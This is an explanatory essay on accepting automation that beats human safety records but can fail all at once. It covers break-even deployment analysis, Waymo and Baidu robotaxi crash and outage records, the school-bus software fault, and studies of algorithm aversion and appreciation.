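# Why organisations accept automation that is safer than people but not fully understood, and whether the gains justify the risks

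## What it means for an automated system to be safer than people

Organisations have long handed work to machines, often partly for safety. Airlines, trading firms, factories and, more recently, taxi companies use systems that do some tasks with less harm than a person would cause. But these organisations often cannot predict how the systems will fail, or how frequently.

Suppose a firm with many sites performs a million operations a year, such as taxi rides or crane lifts. Its human operators cause ten accidents a year, each costing about $1 million. A supplier offers to replace the operators with an automated system that would cause two such accidents a year and save $5 million in running costs. But every site would run the same software, and one fault in it could stop all of them at once, at a cost of $500 million.

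### Counting accidents

An automated system *outperforms people on risk* when it causes a specified harm at a lower rate per unit of exposure than the people who would otherwise do the task. *Exposure* is the amount of activity, measured in units such as miles, flights or hours worked. The *human benchmark* is the rate of harm when people do the task, which for this firm is ten accidents per million operations. A count of accidents means little without the exposure. A trial system with two accidents in 100,000 operations has had fewer accidents than the firm's operators, but its accident rate is twice as high.

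Whether a system is safer than people can also depend on which harm is counted. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a study which estimated that human ride-hail drivers crash once every 15,414 miles. The study estimated that they have a crash with a meaningful risk of injury, which it took to be any impact at 5 mph or more, once every 85,027 miles. A driverless car that crashed once every 50,000 miles would crash less than a third as often as these drivers. But if all its crashes happened at 5 mph or more, it would have crashes with a meaningful risk of injury more often than they do.

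Whether a system counts as safer also depends on which human it is compared with. The same paper cites a legal proposal that uses a hypothetical reasonable driver as the standard, and would free an automated vehicle's makers from liability where the vehicle imitates how such a driver reduces risk. The average driver is an easier standard to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy.

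### One fault, many failures

A comparison of accident rates can also leave out the worst thing a system does. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). An injury count would therefore omit the incident, even though some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

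Engineers call this kind of event a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables many units or safeguards at once. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, adds to its definition that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. Redundancy means keeping spare units in case one breaks, and a spare with the same flaw offers little protection. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports such events in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy for high reliability, and counts them among the major contributors to risk at nuclear plants.

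Many automated cars can fail at once even without a software bug. In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and clusters of driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, stood still at junctions. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) reports that the cars' software treated each dead signal as a four-way stop, which is the standard procedure. This works when a few signals fail, but with signals out over a wide area it led to gridlock, and Waymo suspended its service.

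Simultaneous failures can raise the average loss even when each site fails no more often. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 2% chance a year of a stoppage, and a site that stops alone loses $1 million. The average yearly loss is 100 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $2 million. If all the sites instead stop together, with the same 2% chance, and each still loses $1 million, the average is still $2 million. But sites that stop together usually lose more than they would separately, because none can take over another's work and the repair crew is too small. If the joint stoppage costs $500 million, the average rises to $10 million a year. Similarly, a help line that can handle an occasional stranded car may well be unable to handle a hundred at once. One Wuhan passenger phoned customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news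 report on the service's return.

People can also fail together, for instance when they all follow the same bad instruction. But they are less alike than copies of a program, so a hundred drivers do not normally stop in the same minute.

### Four decisions about one system

Writers on automation often speak of "trust" or "acceptance" as if one party made one choice. At least four parties choose, and each faces a different problem:

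- A customer accepts a system, for example by getting into a driverless taxi.
- An operator relies on it, and so decides how closely to check what it does.
- An organisation deploys it, which means putting it to work.
- A regulator permits it, or refuses to.

These choices diverged after Baidu's service in Wuhan halted on 1 April. Later that month Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences to the whole industry, including companies whose cars had not failed, as The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported from unnamed sources. Pony AI, a rival, kept its existing services running in four cities. Licensing resumed after regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By then residents were posting videos of Baidu's cars back on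 Wuhan's streets, some with safety drivers inside. How far those drivers relied on the software is a separate question from whether Baidu should have been running it. Riders could hail the cars again in parts of the city on 3 August.

Regulators also consider effects that accident rates don't measure. The Straits Times noted that they had frozen approvals once before, in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that driverless taxis would put drivers out of work.

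A customer can sensibly use a system that the firm would have been wiser not to buy, so customers' choices are poor evidence about whether an organisation should deploy it. If an entire fleet stops, the worst likely result for most riders is an unpleasant, late journey, while the operator has to deal with the whole stoppage.

### The deployment test

The organisation's decision depends on *expected loss*, which is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its cost, summed over all outcomes. *Tail risk* is the part of that sum from rare, very costly outcomes. With human operators, the firm expects ten accidents a year at $1 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million. With the automated system, the expected yearly loss is $2 million from ordinary accidents, plus $500 million times the yearly probability of the large failure.

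The basic test is to deploy if

*A* + *S* > *p* × *C*

where *A* is the ordinary accident losses avoided, *S* the operating savings, *p* the yearly probability of a large failure and *C* its cost. Here *A* is $8 million and *S* is $5 million, so the yearly gain before counting the large failure is $13 million. Setting the two sides equal gives the *break-even probability*, the yearly chance of a large failure at which the expected gains vanish:

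*p\** = 13 / 500 = 2.6% a year

That is roughly one large failure every 38 years. The firm gains on average by automating only if the chance is lower.

| Yearly chance of the large failure | Expected loss with people | Expected loss with the system | Firm's net gain from deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10m | $7m | $8m |
| 2% | $10m | $12m | $3m |
| 3% | $10m | $17m | –$2m |

The system has 80% fewer ordinary accidents in every row. At a 2% chance of the large failure, however, its expected loss is higher than the operators', because that failure adds an average of $10 million a year and the avoided accidents save only $8 million. The expected losses are equal when the chance of the large failure is 1.6% (8/500). Between 1.6% and 2.6%, the system would do more harm on average than its operators did, but the firm would still come out ahead because it would save $5 million in running costs.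 The case for deployment in that range rests entirely on those savings, though the firm would naturally cite the accident record.

For simplicity, the test assumes that human operation carries no risk of a large failure. If people could also bring every site to a halt, *p* should be the extra probability that automation adds. The test also assumes that losses count the same whoever bears them, and that one loss of $500 million is as bad as five hundred losses of $1 million. The last assumption is hard to accept for a firm that the single loss would bankrupt.

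### What the firm knows

The firm knows *S* fairly well from its payroll and the supplier's price. It can also estimate *A*, using its own records for the human accident rate and a trial with enough exposure for the system's ordinary rate. The records show the human rate only roughly, because ten accidents in one year could easily be seven or thirteen in the next.

The cost of a large failure is harder to estimate, but there are precedents for its size. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and incurred $170 million in other costs, but saved $50 million on fuel, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. The net loss was $500 million. Delta Air Lines (2024) reported adjusted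 pre-tax income of $1.3 billion for that quarter, including the effects of the outage. CrowdStrike's product had not replaced any human operator, so the case is evidence only of how much a shared fault can cost. That cost seems to vary a good deal between firms, and a firm may not know how slowly it will recover until a failure happens. CNN's *Delta reports profit despite July service meltdown, Helene impacts* reported that Delta took much longer to recover than its competitors because of trouble with its crew-tracking software.

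*C* should also include lost time. Baidu's Wuhan service was out of service for about four months, and the company's shares fell 3.9% when news of the licence freeze came out, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

That leaves *p*, which the firm usually does not know. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why *p* is difficult to establish for software. Unlike hardware, which wears out, software fails when an input triggers a fault that was present from the start. If each input has a small constant probability *q* of triggering a fault, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 – (1 – *q*)*ⁿ*. The firm cannot observe *q* directly, and a run of successes shows only that *q* is probably not large. The firm also cannot assume that a second,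 separately written program would fail at different times from the original. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the reliability levels they consider.

Their strongest conclusion, that testing cannot establish the required reliability in any practical amount of time, applies to systems such as flight controls, which must fail less than once in ten million hours. This firm's target is much less strict, since a 2.6% chance of failure a year is about three failures in a million hours of continuous running. The firm has a different problem because its sites do not count as separate tests of a fault they all share. A thousand vehicles on the road for a year provide a thousand vehicle-years of evidence about ordinary collisions, but only one year of evidence about whether the system that connects them will fail. Ruling out a rare failure of that kind therefore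 takes far longer than establishing the ordinary accident rate.

Outsiders also don't always learn much from a failure. In July, almost four months after the Wuhan stoppage, The Straits Times reported that neither Baidu nor the Chinese government had published details of the cause.

Break-even analysis is useful here because the firm only has to judge whether *p* is above or below 2.6%. Governments use the method for similar reasons. RAND, an American research organisation, applied it to a proposed rule on travel documents at US land borders because the data on terrorism were inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it widely and considers it most helpful when an agency can at least put an upper or lower bound on the uncertain quantity.

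In *Breaking Bad?*, the law professor Farber (2014) doubts that people who cannot estimate a risk can reliably put bounds on it. They may set the bounds too narrowly and exclude unlikely disasters. His example is the failure to foresee that a tsunami might lead to a reactor meltdown. Officials who approve similar projects for years without a disaster also come to treat the risk as insignificant. Farber writes about government agencies and presents his conclusions as tentative, but a firm with a clean record could make the same mistake. If the true chance of the large failure were 5% a year, nearly twice the break-even figure, the firm would still have a 60% chance of avoiding one for its first ten years.

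## How the comparison with people is measured

In the deployment test, *A* stands for the ordinary accident losses that a firm avoids by automating, and it looked fairly easy to estimate. Driverless taxis offer an unusually direct way to try, because they do the same job as human drivers on the same streets, and crash and mileage records exist for both.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes in which someone died or was seriously injured, 95% below the human benchmark of 0.21. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77.

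The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at 3 crashes instead of about 58. A count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is less than a sixth of the number expected from human drivers.

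To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took crashes from police records and mileage from state traffic data for the areas where the cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts. They counted each vehicle in a crash separately, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

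Waymo does this calculation itself but releases the data so that others can repeat it. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists among its own publications. They found significantly fewer injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% below the benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

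The gain is smaller for some types of crash. In the data to June 2026, front-to-rear collisions with injuries are 48% below the benchmark (88 against 169), and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, summarised its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For example, they counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one where somebody complained of pain and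 then left the scene.

Only 22% of the crashes met the criteria for inclusion. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That crash rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep, but that judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. They kept 64 Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 that people would have had. For Waymo to match that number, they would have had to wrongly exclude more than two crashes for each one they kept.

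| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Waymo's estimate, injury crashes | IIHS's estimate, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |
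| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | not covered |

The Austin figure from IIHS means little, because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. The large gap between the two San Francisco estimates is harder to explain, even though they count different harms over different periods and need not agree. One possible reason is that drivers in some cities report fewer of their minor crashes, which would make the human rate there look too low. The table also shows that the comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, because Waymo's own injury rate varies little from city to city, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

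All three analyses depend on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not say whether that was many or few. The good record therefore covers only one company, and a company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

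### What could bias the comparison

IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and corrects its injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks aren't corrected, so any underreporting there would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

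Injury counts may also favour driverless cars because they carry fewer people who could be injured, and none between rides. But airbag deployments, which do not depend on how many people are in the Waymo car, are also 82% below the benchmark.

The benchmark is the average driver, not a careful one. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers, or for taxi drivers across a range of crash types. But careful drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes to match Waymo's cars. Newer vehicles explain little of the difference. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

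Waymo also compares its cars with a modelled attentive driver, but the result depends on when the comparison starts. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. The company said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison starts when the child appears, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining how the cars are meant to behave in those conditions.

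Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow and does not adjust for the time of day. It leaves out freeways because the cars have driven too few miles there. A low injury rate on city streets is therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, where the cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over this fault in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Three more of its cars entered a freeway construction zone on 5 November. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The department said the latest incidents came after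 Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rates even on city streets. Cars that block a junction during a power cut would not raise them either. In May 2026 Waymo also reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The comparison also omits crashes in which a Waymo car causes two others to collide but is not touched itself, because police records leave out untouched vehicles too.

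### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very large fleet may record few or none. When no failures have been recorded, a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that record.

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 – *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

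(1 – *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 – *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about –3. For small *p*, ln(1 – *p*) is close to –*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, for instance, one can exclude a failure rate above about 1%.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

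Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, mostly while carrying paying passengers rather than testing, which is relevant to the case for releasing such cars early. But Kalra and Paddock's standard also requires that nobody died in those miles. Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries, and says it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

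Waymo's published figures imply that at most three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal, leaving aside any for which it could not get the police report. If all three were, the death rate would be about the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. This is unlikely, because most serious crashes are not fatal, but the figures do not rule it out. A single fatal crash would raise the distance needed to show that the cars' death rate is no higher than that average from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national average is a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars cause fewer serious crashes than people do on the same streets. It also makes a lower death rate likely, but does not yet show one.

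The firm in the running example is much worse off, because each year gives it only one trial of its large failure. To rule out the break-even yearly chance of 2.6% with 95% confidence, it would need 3 / 0.026, or about 115 years without a failure. After ten years without one, it could rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%, ten times the break-even figure. Even at 50% confidence, it would need 26 years. Other firms' experience could shorten the wait, but only if their systems were similar enough to be informative and did not all fail together.

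The rule also assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial. But Waymo keeps changing its software, and in 2025 one of those changes introduced a fault into the whole fleet.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting how other road users would move. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while children were still getting on or off. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect.

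On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

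Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By 20 November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were boarding and leaving buses. In an email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A district spokesperson said Waymo "refused to cease operations" at those times (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

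Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, but it changed nothing in the cars because they had already received the remedy, an update, in November. Violations continued after the update. Austin recorded its twentieth on 1 December and had about two dozen by late January. Sources differ on how many came after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five in November alone, while CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports four or more by January. Some of the difference may come from incidents that happened while the update was still reaching the cars.

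At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the Waymo car, and one passed it afterwards. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correctly fixing the software's predictions would not have prevented this error.

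Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out that none of the incidents under investigation had led to a collision, and said that the company's vehicles performed better around school buses than human drivers do. The first point is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 illegal passes without a collision exclude only a collision risk above about 12% per pass, and even a much lower risk would be unacceptable.

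The second point is doubtful, at least for Austin in those months. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, divided 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get a rate of 12%. He put the rate for human drivers at about 1%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars drive much further. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply some 52,000 miles a year for each car, against perhaps 12,000 for a private car. Adjusting for mileage cuts the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. The gap could be wider if only miles driven in school hours were counted, since taxis do much of their driving at other times.

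Koopman also doubts Waymo's explanation of the fault, because many of the videos show cars that neither stopped nor visibly slowed. He argues that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in every specific situation, which is stricter than beating an average. Under the deployment test, a firm could offset extra danger near school buses with fewer crashes at intersections. His standard would be hard to check from crash records, because most situations are too rare to produce many crashes. Cameras on Austin's buses supplied the evidence in this case, but he writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see the cars.

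On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the Austin violations recorded by January came before the fix, so the agency must be counting many more incidents than those. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB said in January that its own investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

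The fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect Waymo's injury rates. Koopman takes it as proof that past miles cannot show new software is safe, because the cars had driven most of their first 100 million miles on other versions. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in road-safety research and that it tests each release separately before using it. Versions share much of their behaviour, so the older miles are still some evidence about a newer version. But each version is driven for relatively few miles. The August release was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles. If it had no serious crashes in that time, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate under the rule of three would be 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21.

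## When individuals accept or reject a better-performing system

People do not always use a system that performs better. *Algorithm aversion* is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs better. *Algorithm appreciation* is a tendency to rely more on an algorithm than on a person. Experiments have found both, in one case with almost the same task. Most of these experiments involve forecasts, where a wrong choice costs a little money, so they are only indirect evidence about machines that can injure people.

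### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, the task was to predict how well past business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In the other two experiments, people and a model ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers.

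Four of the experiments varied what participants saw before they chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, another saw a person's forecasts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

The model was always more accurate than people, whose average error was 15–29% larger in forecasts about the students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about the airline passengers. But participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen the person's forecasts. Of those who saw both, 83% had watched the model do better than the person.

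The size of the effect varied widely. Correlations calculated from the published test statistics show how much seeing the model's forecasts affected the choice, with 0 meaning that it made no difference and 1 meaning that it completely determined the choice. The correlations comparing participants who saw both sets of forecasts with those who had not seen the model's were 0.38 and 0.23 in the two student experiments that allow the comparison, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's advantage was much larger. A larger advantage may therefore weaken the aversion, though participants in the airline experiments were also recruited online rather than through a university laboratory.

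People seem to have rejected the model partly because they expected too much of it. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about six correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. This lower estimate was more realistic, but it didn't justify betting on a person whose errors were twice as large. Participants also judged people less severely. Seeing the model's forecasts reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing a person's forecasts reduced confidence in that person in only one.

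In three further experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. People's changes often make forecasts worse, but a tight limit on the changes limits the damage. In the first student experiment, the model's average error was about 4.5 percentiles smaller than people's. If participants could move each forecast by no more than four percentiles, the model would keep some of that advantage even if every change were in the wrong direction. This reasoning doesn't apply when an operator can override a machine completely.

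Companies also pass up useful algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, but this may be because better-run firms are more likely to adopt algorithms.

### Taking an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency by giving people identical advice and changing only its label. Participants made an estimate, received advice from "an algorithm" or from other people, and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

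weight on advice = (final estimate – first estimate) / (advice – first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely made people more accurate.

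The result held for less obviously mathematical tasks. When 215 participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the algorithm a weight of 37% and people a weight of 21%. When 286 participants predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 38% for the algorithm and 26% for people. On average, 119 academics asked to predict the outcome of this last experiment expected participants to give the algorithm less weight than people.

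These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants were willing to use the algorithm, but they had not seen it make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were also either indifferent or inclined to choose the model. Those experiments showed that seeing the model's errors can put people off using it.

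Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they would otherwise use. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and their own forecast. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgment.

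Experts may be harder to persuade. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public, who gave it more weight. The two groups differed in other ways (67 of the professionals were men, for instance), so expertise may not be the only cause. But organisations often ask their most experienced staff to judge a new system, and they may underrate it.

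Even people who favour an algorithm can underuse it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's advice was based on estimates from 314 people. An average of that many guesses is much more reliable than a single guess, so participants should have adopted the advice almost entirely, but they moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it.

### Capability and personal treatment

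Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain the mixed results by combining 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total. They propose that people prefer an AI system when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer a person.

The paper measures preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27 in favour of AI; otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of humans. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case, and the human's rating would be higher about 64% of the time in the second. Both tendencies are modest, and many people go against them.

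Qin and colleagues also report all four combinations after removing eight outlying results:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | –0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | –0.47 | –0.36 |

The –0.43 is the more informative result because people preferred a human at a task where they thought the AI was more capable, whereas it isn't surprising that they avoid a system they think is worse. The figure is based on only 14 samples, but it stayed negative when the researchers divided the studies differently. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances.

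The two conditions fit most of the earlier experiments. Guessing a stranger's weight needs no personal treatment, and most people probably expect an algorithm to be good with numbers. Seeing a model miss its targets makes it look less capable, which would move a task from the top row of the table to the bottom. Predicting romantic attraction fits less well. It seems personal, yet participants still relied more on the algorithm, perhaps because they were predicting a stranger's feelings and not receiving advice about their own.

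The framework is only a loose guide to any single case. Even when both conditions hold, four out of five new studies should fall between –0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. The articles also date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot, and opinions of what AI can do have probably changed since. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 136 studies and found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

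Studies also differ in whether they measure attitudes, such as confidence in a system, or behaviour, meaning whether people choose or use it. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. In the 2015 experiments, for example, participants who had watched the model were about as confident in its forecasts as in a person's, but most of them bet on the person. A survey that finds equal confidence in a person and an algorithm may therefore overstate how many people would pick the algorithm.

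Some interventions do change people's choices. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55. They suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. But neither method tells people how often the algorithm is wrong, so either could increase the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one.

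### How safe driverless cars have to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that survey respondents wanted driverless cars to be several times safer than human-driven ones. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attributed such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

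That belief can make a strict demand reasonable. If a driver crashes half as often as the average, a car that crashes 40% less often than the average would crash more often than that driver does. Most drivers can also be better than average, because a few bad drivers can cause a large share of the crashes. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over some period and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, so each of the nine crashes half as often as the average and would be right to want a car at least twice as safe as the average driver.

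But few drivers have enough evidence to know that they are among the nine. At the crash rate in Waymo's human benchmark, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 22 years. An average driver would therefore have a 64% chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without an injury crash is weak evidence that a person is better than average, and much weaker evidence that they are several times better.

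A taxi passenger, unlike a car owner, compares an automated driver with a stranger rather than with themselves. Logg and colleagues' results suggest that such a passenger might be more willing to accept automation, since people chose the algorithm more readily over a stranger's forecast than over their own. Many passengers have accepted driverless taxis. Most of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles to June 2026 were with paying customers.

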